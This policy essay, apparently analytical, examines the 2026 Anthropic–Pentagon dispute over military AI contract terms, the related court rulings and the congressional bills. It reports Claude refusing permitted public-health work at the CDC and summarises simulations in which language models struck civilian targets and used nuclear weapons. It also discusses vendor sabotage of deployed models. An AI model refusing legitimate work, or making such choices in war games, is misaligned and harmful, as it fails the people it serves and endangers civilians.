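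The official who complained to Axios about gray areas had a point about both restrictions. If an officer approves an attack on a group of ten vehicles and the software chooses when to strike each one, reasonable people could disagree about whether a human decided on each attack. The surveillance restriction is no easier to apply. Anthropic warned the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", so an analyst with a permitted foreign target could break the restriction without noticing. Lawyers could spend weeks on such a question in peacetime, but staff may have only minutes during an operation, and a cautious contractor might block the use until someone answers.

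The clause would change who resolves the ambiguity but would not remove it, since "lawful" can be just as hard to apply as "mass surveillance". Military lawyers already advise commanders during operations, and a commander can act on their advice without consulting a supplier. This is faster, but it gives nobody outside the government a say. Anthropic offered a partial remedy during the talks by proposing contract language that disclaimed any operational veto. Such language could settle who decides whether an operation goes ahead, but might still leave open who decides whether a restriction applies to it.

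The fourth argument is that separate vendor policies are hard to administer. Each developer writes its own policy and revises it on its own schedule, and prime contractors may reword the terms they pass on. If a planning system sends some requests to Gemini and others to Grok, its operators would have to know which model is answering to know what they could ask. Across thousands of systems, that means a lot of legal review and training, and probably some mistakes. Under a standard clause, operators would have to follow only the law and the military's own orders, whichever model they used.

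Katsas accepted similar reasoning for excluding Anthropic altogether. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. Anthropic had suggested narrower measures, such as excluding Claude only from systems with a plausible link to lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, or writing special contract terms for sensitive uses. These measures would still have required someone to sort the systems, which Hegseth wanted to avoid.

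Ease of administration is a better argument for uniform terms than for having no restrictions. The Pentagon could put the same list of forbidden uses in every contract, and that list could include fully autonomous weapons. Defenders of "any lawful use" terms therefore need one of the other arguments too.

### Michael's memorandum and the three incidents

Michael drew on several of these arguments in his memorandum of March 2. He described a danger that grew in stages, from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. According to him, Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded a role in approving operations, used the private talks for publicity, and then questioned a use of Claude while military operations were under way. He also feared that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating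 "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic replied that every large language model is opaque and that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own. The Pentagon had also cited the company's foreign employees, and Anthropic answered that many leading AI companies have them. Since the government later conceded that Claude is no riskier than other large language models, its case against Anthropic rests largely on the company's behavior. Michael offered three incidents as evidence, two in the memorandum and a third in his later declarations.

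Michael's memorandum did not give the basis for his charge that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. In a declaration on March 24, he traced the charge to the disputed December 4 proposal for exceptions by phone. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in the military's decision-making, and says Amodei told the Pentagon he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

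Officers had reason to dislike such an arrangement, but the calls would have concerned only the two forbidden uses. Anthropic pointed out that Hegseth had never said he intended to use Claude for either. The incident shows how a restriction might hamper a future operation, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to supervise military operations in general.

Michael wrote that the Anthropic executive's comment to a contractor about a military operation "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports that Anthropic put into the record identify the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

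Katsas called the incident a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, while the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record what the executive's concern was. Michael's memorandum fits poorly with Katsas's description. He wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, and if he was right, unclear wording did not cause the incident.

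Military planners could still take the question as a warning that a supplier that asks about a clearly permitted use might do more in a doubtful case. But this is a prediction about Anthropic's conduct, and the only known facts behind it are a remark to a contractor and Amodei's later assurance that Anthropic did not object.

**Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control.** Michael raised the agency's problems with Claude in his declarations, and government lawyers brought them up repeatedly. This is the only one of the three incidents in which Claude demonstrably failed to do a government customer's work. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic says it worked promptly on a fix, but an email from the winter negotiations still described the issue as "now almost resolved".

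The episode supports the worry about dependable tools more than the clause, because the refusals came from the model's training. The agency needed a version suited to public health work, or a contractual deadline for correcting unwanted refusals. A military buyer with the same problem would need the same things sooner.

### Making models replaceable

If a vendor's refusal is dangerous because the Pentagon depends on that vendor, the Pentagon can reduce its dependence as well as oppose the refusal. Michael's plan to run several vendors' models is a start. Wei and Shu propose to go further and have the state keep control of the decisions around a model even when a company owns the model.

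In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models supply only analysis, in a common format. Government-owned software chooses which model handles each task, applies the military's own limits, and sends serious recommendations to a person for approval. It also records which model and version produced each answer. If a supplier withdraws, the software sends the task to another model or falls back to a reduced service. Their proposed test for buyers is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Claude's role on classified networks in early 2026 would probably have failed that test.

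Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiment. They also withhold the system's inner workings as proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would perform or what it would cost. Even a good version could only route a task to a model that will comply, so it would be little help if every available model had learned to refuse the same request.

Trope (2026) argues in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights that let it modify and upgrade AI systems with or without the contractor's participation. With those rights and a copy of the model's parameters, the government could in principle retrain a model to stop refusing a task. It would also need the engineers and computers, and the developer would have to hand over some of its most valuable property, which it might resist more strongly than it resists the clause.

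The argument from dependence is weaker if a military system can switch models in an afternoon. One vendor's refusal then matters little more than a declined bid, and the Pentagon has less need to demand "any lawful use" from every company. But using more vendors would make the administrative problem worse, because operators might have to learn another policy for each one.

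## The vendor's case: a developer may refuse uses it judges unsafe

Anthropic would have to decide what it was willing to sell even if the Pentagon could quickly replace Claude. It forbids the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare mainly because it expects the model to make mistakes. Its main reason for forbidding mass surveillance of Americans is that it expects Claude to be good at it. The company also holds that a private firm may decline to take part in either, even if its reasons don't persuade the buyer.

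Anthropic does not always keep these reasons separate. It told the appeals court that Claude was "not safe for either use", which makes both restrictions sound like judgments about the product's quality. But a better model would weaken the case for the weapons restriction and strengthen the case for the surveillance restriction.

### Reliability and autonomous weapons

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and accepted that they might prove critical to American defense. He called the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy. He wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the systems' reliability, but that it had not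 accepted.

*Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, so a weapon might fire on its own side, fail in its mission or escalate a conflict by accident. The source called this a product safety judgment and denied that Anthropic was accusing the Pentagon of planning such a use. A car engine manufacturer might refuse on similar grounds to sell an engine for a helicopter, without claiming any say over where the helicopter flies.

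If reliability were the only reason for the weapons restriction, the restriction would lapse once models were reliable enough. Amodei's statement sets no error rate or test for that, so Anthropic alone would decide when they were. A buyer could fairly complain that it had no way to show that a model was reliable enough.

Amodei has a second reason, which better models would make more pressing. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, his main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". A handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, and a perfectly reliable drone might carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers could object to.

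Legal controls could address that concern. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, perhaps with a judge or legal review panel holding an off switch. He would also ban their use inside the United States. Anthropic could therefore keep its weapons restriction even after Claude became reliable if no such controls existed.

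Some people with combat experience also want to keep human judgment in war, for reasons that don't depend on any particular model. Paul Scharre, who served as a sniper in Afghanistan, told Luisa Rodriguez that watching a potential target through his scope had shaped his view. He also warned of "flash wars" that escalate faster than people can stop them. But he expects competition to push militaries toward autonomy. The interview also cites a question from Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, about how the United States would respond if its rivals fielded machines that made bad decisions faster. A military facing such rivals might choose a fast but unreliable weapon over a slower one.

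### Language models in simulated wars

Two recent experiments suggest that language models are unreliable in military decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts to see which targets the models would choose. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 were each used in 30 runs, with one model controlling all six fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country could take three actions from a menu of 30. The menu included 15 strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use sites such as bridges and power plants, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

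All three models attacked civilian sites, which violates a basic rule of the laws of war. At least one such strike occurred in about two-thirds of the LLaMA-3.1 runs, a third of the GPT-4o runs and a sixth of the Gemini-2.5 runs. The models also chose more harmful targets as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty estimate based on past attacks, and the average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

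The models mostly avoided civilian sites. Each run allowed up to 252 actions, and a program choosing at random would have attacked about 42 civilian sites. LLaMA-3.1, the worst of the three models, averaged 3.47, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and he acknowledged that a menu with so many strikes might have encouraged aggression. Still, the menu labeled the targets plainly, so the models could not have mistaken a hospital for a barracks. An army would not tolerate even a low rate of strikes on targets labeled as civilian.

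In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and the options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

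Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the game made its chosen action more severe. No model took any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2's record is the most useful for judging reliability. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Anyone who saw only the open-ended games would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all of those against other models. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Either way, a change in the setting made a passive player very aggressive, which is the kind of unpredictability that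 Anthropic's source described to Shah.

Payne's experiment had no human players either, though he cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Developers have released newer models since both experiments, and neither researcher tested Claude Gov.

Neither experiment tested a weapon. The models read descriptions of a situation and picked from a list, without having to identify a target from sensor data or cope with jamming. Existing autonomous defenses, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's close-in guns, have a much narrower job. In *National Security & Defense*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker pointed out that engineers can design these systems for their scenarios because the scenarios are well defined. The experiments are therefore decent evidence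 against giving a general language model open-ended control over force, but only weak evidence against autonomous weapons as a class.

Drinkall's test results are more directly relevant to operational planning, which Anthropic permits, because he designed the test for systems that suggest plans to commanders. If a model sometimes proposes an attack on a hospital, Anthropic is relying on a person to notice and reject it. That is a real safeguard if the person has time to think, but a much weaker one at the 14 seconds per strike that Sankar's figures for Maven imply.

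### Who judges whether a model is ready

The Pentagon can reply that it tests models itself and doesn't need a vendor's opinion on whether they are ready. Anthropic helped this argument when it rebutted the charge that it might sabotage Claude, telling the appeals court that every model goes through "rigorous and multilayered" government testing before deployment. If those tests can catch deliberate sabotage, perhaps they can also establish whether Claude is fit to control a weapon.

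Anthropic's partial answer is that the developer knows more about how a model tends to fail, even though government evaluators know far more about combat. Amodei justified the guardrails on this ground in his January emails. A model that behaves well in one set of tests may also behave badly elsewhere, as GPT-5.2's change under deadlines suggests. But this weakens Anthropic's reassurance about sabotage, because the same tests could miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

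The company would be more consistent if it said that testing reduces both risks without eliminating either. Commanders might reasonably accept the remaining risk of error in a desperate war, and a developer might just as reasonably decline to supply the weapon.

### Surveillance that the law already allows

Anthropic restricts surveillance uses mainly because of what Claude could do when it works as intended, though the company also warned that Claude could misread its instructions and collect too much. Amodei wrote in his February statement that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for huge numbers of people.

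Until recently, such profiling took too much labor to be used on most people. If an analyst needs one working day to profile one person from purchased records, profiling a million people would take about 4,000 analysts a year, and an agency would have to justify that budget. A small team with a capable model might be able to do the same work.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he thinks the government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Previously, nobody could have sorted through that many recordings, but AI could transcribe and cross-reference them to map the loyalties of many or most citizens. Amodei told the Pentagon by email that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

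Defenders of an "any lawful use" clause can argue that Congress knows about these purchases and has chosen to leave them legal. Amodei himself mentions that the purchases have drawn opposition from both parties. But most of that debate has been about whether agencies may buy the data. Congress could tolerate agencies buying a few suspects' location records without having decided that a model may profile everyone in the country.

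A new law could make this argument obsolete. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for closing the "data broker loophole", which lets agencies buy data from private companies and analyze it in bulk. If Congress closed it, "any lawful use" would no longer include that practice, and Anthropic's restriction would add little protection for purchased data. Recordings of public conversations would probably need a separate rule.

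The right outcome would be less clear if Congress debated AI profiling and expressly allowed it. Anthropic could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up with AI. But Amodei also calls domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate" in his January essay, and a statute might not change his mind. If the company still refused, it would have to rely on its freedom as a seller.

### A seller's freedom to refuse

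Anthropic made that argument most directly in its appeals brief. The company wrote that if it and the Pentagon cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together." It accepted that the Pentagon can choose its contractors, cancel a contract for convenience or have a prime contractor drop a subcontractor. In return, it wanted to be free to keep its terms without the government declaring it a security threat.

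The company also presented the restrictions as part of its identity. According to the brief, it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. It is a public-benefit corporation, which under Delaware law is meant to produce a public benefit as well as profits. It argued in the California case that removing the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

The argument that a developer may refuse uses it judges unsafe is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on error rates or gaps in surveillance law. But it would equally protect a vendor that refused for bad reasons, including one that refused to help defend Taiwan. The argument shows that Anthropic may refuse such uses, but it doesn't show that anyone else should refuse them.

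A seller can give up this freedom by signing a contract without restrictions. The government might also override it, as Hegseth threatened to do with the Defense Production Act. The freedom is hardest to defend once the military depends on the product, which was Thayer's objection.

Retired senior military officers and former secretaries of the military services supported Anthropic's request that the appeals court suspend the designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported it, in their personal capacities. Supporting the request did not require any of them to agree with where Anthropic set its limits.

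### The uses Anthropic permits

Anthropic's limits can look arbitrary because its policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. A cyberattack on a power grid could kill people, and software that profiles foreigners can use the same methods as software that profiles Americans.

Amodei's general rule is that a democracy may defend itself with AI in any way that would not make it "more like our autocratic adversaries". The rule explains fairly well why foreign intelligence is treated differently from domestic surveillance. A government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns to stay in power, while a foreign intelligence service usually has no such power over the people it studies. But the rule protects democratic government more than privacy, so it gives little protection to a foreigner whose messages Claude analyzes.

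Cyber operations are harder to reconcile with the vendor's case. The court in California recorded that the risk of error grows when a model acts with little human supervision. That applies to a model attacking a network as well as to one steering a drone. Anthropic could answer that a mistaken shot can kill someone immediately, while people can often repair a damaged computer system. That is a sensible reason to worry about weapons first, but it doesn't explain why the policy restricts autonomy in weapons and apparently not in cyber operations.

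The contract terms also don't match the concerns in Amodei's essay. The Decoder listed the four tools he thinks autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda and AI strategic advisers. He treats domestic surveillance and propaganda as absolute lines and finds the other two harder to judge. Yet the two limits Anthropic kept with the Pentagon covered surveillance and autonomous weapons, not propaganda. Perhaps the company kept the terms it thought most likely to matter in military work, after agreeing to drop most of the rest. If so, the final list was partly a bargaining position, though that doesn't make either limit unreasonable.

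### Commercial motives

Hegseth dismissed Anthropic's stance as "corporate virtue-signaling", and the company could plausibly have commercial motives. A reputation for caution may help Anthropic recruit researchers and win business customers who worry about risk, and a public fight with the Pentagon publicizes that reputation. The company would also suffer if the public blamed Claude for killing civilians.

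Anthropic knew of Hegseth's threats when it refused, and it then lost its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though that is the company's own figure.

Anthropic may still have expected to limit the damage. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. The company's court estimate of what the government's measures as a whole would cost it was much less reassuring. In an interview on the day of the ban, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that Anthropic had wanted a deal from the beginning and that the Pentagon had never meaningfully accepted the two exceptions. Anthropic kept exchanging drafts into March, which fits his account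 better than it fits a publicity stunt.

Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Shah. If so, Anthropic turned down no known order for either use, and it risked all its other military business to keep two terms barring uses the Pentagon said it did not plan. That looks more like conviction than salesmanship. Motives are hard to prove, but the claim about reliability doesn't depend on them, because anyone with access to Claude can check how often it chooses the wrong target.

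## The case for limits set by law rather than by contract

Some critics think that neither Amodei's convictions nor Hegseth's should settle how the military uses AI. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made this argument a week before the ban in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026). He accepted much of what each side wanted. He agreed that a company may choose its customers and its terms, and that the Pentagon may respond by buying elsewhere. He also agreed that no one would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. But he objected to a defense secretary and the head of a young company negotiating rules for the whole country with no democratic input.

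He asked readers who sided with Anthropic to imagine a vendor such as xAI refusing to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a different president in 2029.

He argued that, in practice, a vendor's refusal can't constrain the government, because another vendor will sell it an unrestricted model. The Pentagon then did roughly what he predicted, moving most of its classified work from Claude to other models by September. A statute would still apply after a change of supplier or president, though a later Congress could repeal it.

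### What contracts leave uncovered

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism of "regulation by contract." Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, points out that a contract binds only those who sign it. Anthropic's restrictions never applied to Google or xAI, so they stopped covering a task when the Pentagon moved it from Claude to Gemini or Grok.

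Most of the terms are also secret. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic, but disclosed only parts of the text and did not identify the type of contract. The type determines what a vendor can do if it thinks the government has broken the terms. Under an ordinary federal contract, the vendor must usually keep working and seek money afterward. An "other transaction" agreement, like Anthropic's July 2025 award, falls outside the law that governs those disputes, so the vendor has only the procedures it negotiated. Tillipman argues that outsiders who do not know the type cannot tell whether a company's "red lines" are enforceable.

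The parties can also rewrite the terms quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced amendments on March 2, days after the deal. Tillipman attributes them to a public backlash, including a user boycott, rather than to any formal review. The amendments added a promise about surveillance, but the same two parties could weaken it later, perhaps without telling anyone.

A contract does the least for the people its limits are supposed to protect. If an agency broke its contract with the vendor by using Claude to profile a hundred thousand Americans, it would already have the profiles by the time the vendor objected. The people profiled did not sign the contract, so they would normally have no claim under it, and they would probably never learn of the breach. They would still have their constitutional rights, which don't depend on what the vendor negotiated.

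Tillipman acknowledges that technical controls might work better than promises, because a filter can block a forbidden use as it happens. Anthropic has no such control over Claude Gov. Tillipman also thinks Hegseth's January memorandum can be read as covering filters and refusals as well as contract terms. On that reading, a vendor that accepted the clause but relied on its filters could face the same dispute.

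A company's published principles cannot substitute for law either. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement to *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution" as the public ones. Judge Katsas had counted that constitution among the reasons the Pentagon might doubt Claude, whereas Abiri objects that it may not apply to military models at all. He credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company has. But he thinks "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics" should decide on the use of AI to pick bombing targets, and that the decision should not depend on one executive's courage.

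Abiri also has some evidence that a company's values differ from the public's. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organization asked about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model, and the resulting list overlapped with the company's own by only about half. The exercise concerned a general chatbot, so it doesn't show what the public would want from a military one.

A law would also need officials who can tell whether the military is obeying it. Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon has limited ability to oversee models and data that it mostly rents. Palantir owns Maven Smart System, for example, although taxpayers paid for its development. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop and maintain key parts of its AI infrastructure, starting with data systems. They accept that this would be costly and inefficient at first, and they would still let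 the Pentagon buy commercial technology.

Contracts are still useful. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues for using purchasing to govern military AI, because a buyer can turn legal aims into technical requirements before anyone builds the system. This fits Rozenshtein's proposal, in which Congress would decide what the military may buy and what companies must build into it. Contracts would then carry out limits that the public had a chance to debate.

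### Foreigners and allied governments

Anthropic's two limits also do not protect many of the people military AI affects. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a March 2026 Oxford commentary, Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals. The Pentagon could use Claude to profile every adult in a friendly country without breaking Anthropic's terms. Allies have worried about the reach of American intelligence since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

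Amodei's worry about entrenched power applies less to foreigners, but they may face a worse danger. In a war zone, software that wrongly marks someone as a threat can lead to detention or an airstrike. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) lists both among the risks of collecting civilians' data on a large scale.

The weapons limit is similarly narrow, because it doesn't cover AI that suggests targets for a person to approve. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Those results are a poor guide to current models, but they show why a person's approval may not be enough, especially at the pace of the Iran campaign, in which the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

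Allied governments had a more immediate problem in March. Some members of NATO and of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had built Anthropic's models into shared platforms. Rosen wrote that the designation left them unsure whether they could legally keep using Claude, who would pay to remove it and how soon Washington might require that. Britain was exposed because its Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir.

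The formal designations covered Pentagon procurements, so the risk was probably greatest for joint systems and smaller for software that an ally bought and ran itself. The broader worry is harder to dismiss, because an American president had turned, with little warning, against a supplier that allies relied on. Rosen suggested that China might be the only clear winner, and that countries choosing between American and Chinese technology would take note. That is plausible, but she did not name a country that had changed its plans.

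Allies would have no vote on an American statute either, but they might at least be able to read its rules. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), thinks Congress is responding partly to allied concern about autonomous systems killing civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

### The bills of 2026

Senators introduced at least six bills on military AI in the first half of 2026. None is known to have passed either chamber on its own, but several shaped the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy.

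| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions | Relation to the Senate defense bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans AI for nuclear launch, domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement | Has the same three bans, without Slotkin's waiver |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Sets rules for testing, review and human judgment | Main source of the text on autonomous weapons |
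| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly; Subramanyam in the House | Requires that commanders understand a weapon and its setting; preserves targeting records | Includes substantial portions |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Requires oversight of high-risk uses; bans AI for nuclear targeting | Omits the ban on nuclear targeting |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Names an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Has a similar rule on the chain of command |
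| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Orders a study of how AI affects military skills | Included |

Senator Slotkin's bill comes closest to Anthropic's position. Her office's summary in *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) supports rapid military adoption of AI but argues that some decisions must stay with people however good the machines become. The bill would let the defense secretary waive its weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than a trained human operator, a test that Amodei's February statement did not include.

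Gillibrand's bill would give Congress more control. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it would let the Pentagon field autonomous weapons in a few listed categories, such as missile interception. Before the Pentagon could field any other kind, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the specific system. The bill would also require companies supplying advanced models to report security breaches within 72 hours.

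The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a looser rule. Section 1647 of its bill would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", including the ability to supervise and stop a weapon. The bill would also ban lethal force by autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

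That phrase comes from existing Pentagon policy, and it does not require a human decision on each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional analyst's example in which a person assesses the area and deploys a weapon that then operates autonomously. The Senate bill could therefore allow weapons that Anthropic's restriction forbids. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Anyone who wants Congress to set the limits has to accept that they may be weaker than the vendor's.

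The surveillance provision is harder to judge. According to Bloomberg Law, the Senate bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Taken literally, the ban is broader than Anthropic's limit, which concerns mass surveillance. But Just Security says it covers only "certain" domestic activities, and Liang found the text less specific than the rival Democratic proposals. If the final version only repeats existing protections, it may do little about the purchased data that worried Amodei.

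The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. Two provisions pushed by Representative Sara Jacobs would set up a program for reporting AI incidents (Section 1502) and make the Pentagon update its autonomous weapons policy (Section 1524). The advocacy group ARI warned that the House draft fell short. ARI's leader signed a letter urging Congress to require that a human operator approve each target and have enough time for "genuine judgment".

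The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June, but a July 14 motion to begin debate got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong limits, and on November 17, Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) still called for passage. The bill was probably still pending in early December 2026, which would not be unusual because the two chambers typically pass a compromise in December or January.

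### Delay and secrecy

Congress moves more slowly than the events it would regulate. The formal designation of Anthropic came less than eight weeks after Hegseth's memorandum, while the Senate committee's text has been pending for about six months. Deadlines can be long even after a bill becomes law. Last year's defense act gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, though developers release new models many times a year.

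This argument works better against detailed technical standards than against bans on particular uses. A rule that AI may not launch a nuclear weapon doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. Congress can also correct mistakes in the defense act it passes every year. It has used past acts to bar government purchases from Huawei and DeepSeek. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that strict rules could expire after one or two years, which would force lawmakers to review them.

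Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because much military use of AI is classified and few people can check how officials interpret a vague rule. González, interviewed by Responsible Statecraft, called the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole that could make Slotkin's bill meaningless. Klare thought the exceptions were strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". The Senate bill also relies on a testing office whose funding would fall by two-thirds under the Pentagon's budget request, according to Liang.

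But a vendor has even less access than Congress, whose committees can receive classified briefings and demand records. Kelly's bill would preserve records of targeting decisions, and Schiff's would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Those measures would give Congress a better chance of finding a violation than a vendor has, though they would not guarantee it.

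Until a law passes, a vendor's restriction may be the only specific barrier to a use that existing law allows. Even a temporary barrier has some value while Congress debates. The government can buy another model, as Rozenshtein points out, but replacing Claude took months. Anthropic's refusal also helped start the debate in Congress. Liang links the Senate's interest to unease over the administration's changes to military AI policy, and describes the dispute as part of that background.

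Congress could protect vendors that refuse certain uses of their technology while it works on permanent rules. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped federal agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee, 16 to 25, along party lines, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. Neither Just Security nor Basumallik and colleagues describe a similar protection in either chamber's defense bill. A vendor that keeps its restrictions until Congress acts therefore still risks the treatment Anthropic received.

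## Whether a usage restriction is a security risk: two court rulings

Hegseth excluded Anthropic in March 2026 under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the two designations in different courts. A challenge to a Section 3252 designation can start in an ordinary trial court, but Congress requires every FASCSA challenge to go to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation on August 27. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1 on September 25 (No. 26-1049, 192 F.4th 537).

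The two courts applied different definitions of a supply chain risk, so each could be right about the statute it considered. Their accounts of why the Pentagon acted are much harder to reconcile.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress wrote Section 3252 before FASCSA. In 2010 a Senate committee worried that suppliers might introduce counterfeit or malicious code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Congress passed FASCSA in 2018 with similar wording but some important changes.

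| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might affect | A national security system | A covered information technology product |
| With what result | Someone spies on the system, or denies, disrupts or degrades its use | Someone spies on the product, or denies, disrupts or manipulates its use |
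| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond come first, unless an urgent security interest requires immediate action |

Suppose Anthropic trains a new Claude model to decline to choose targets unless a person approves each one, and tells the Pentagon before delivery. Under Lin's reading of Section 3252, this is not a supply chain risk, because the company is not an adversary and has hidden nothing. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of FASCSA, it probably is one, because a person has designed the product in a way that denies the military a function. If Anthropic instead secretly trained the model to give bad targeting advice, that would very likely meet both definitions.

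### Judge Lin on back doors and trust

Under Secretary Michael's main fear in his March memorandum was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found nothing in the record to support this fear, and the government gradually stopped defending it. On March 17, Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he filed another declaration that discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

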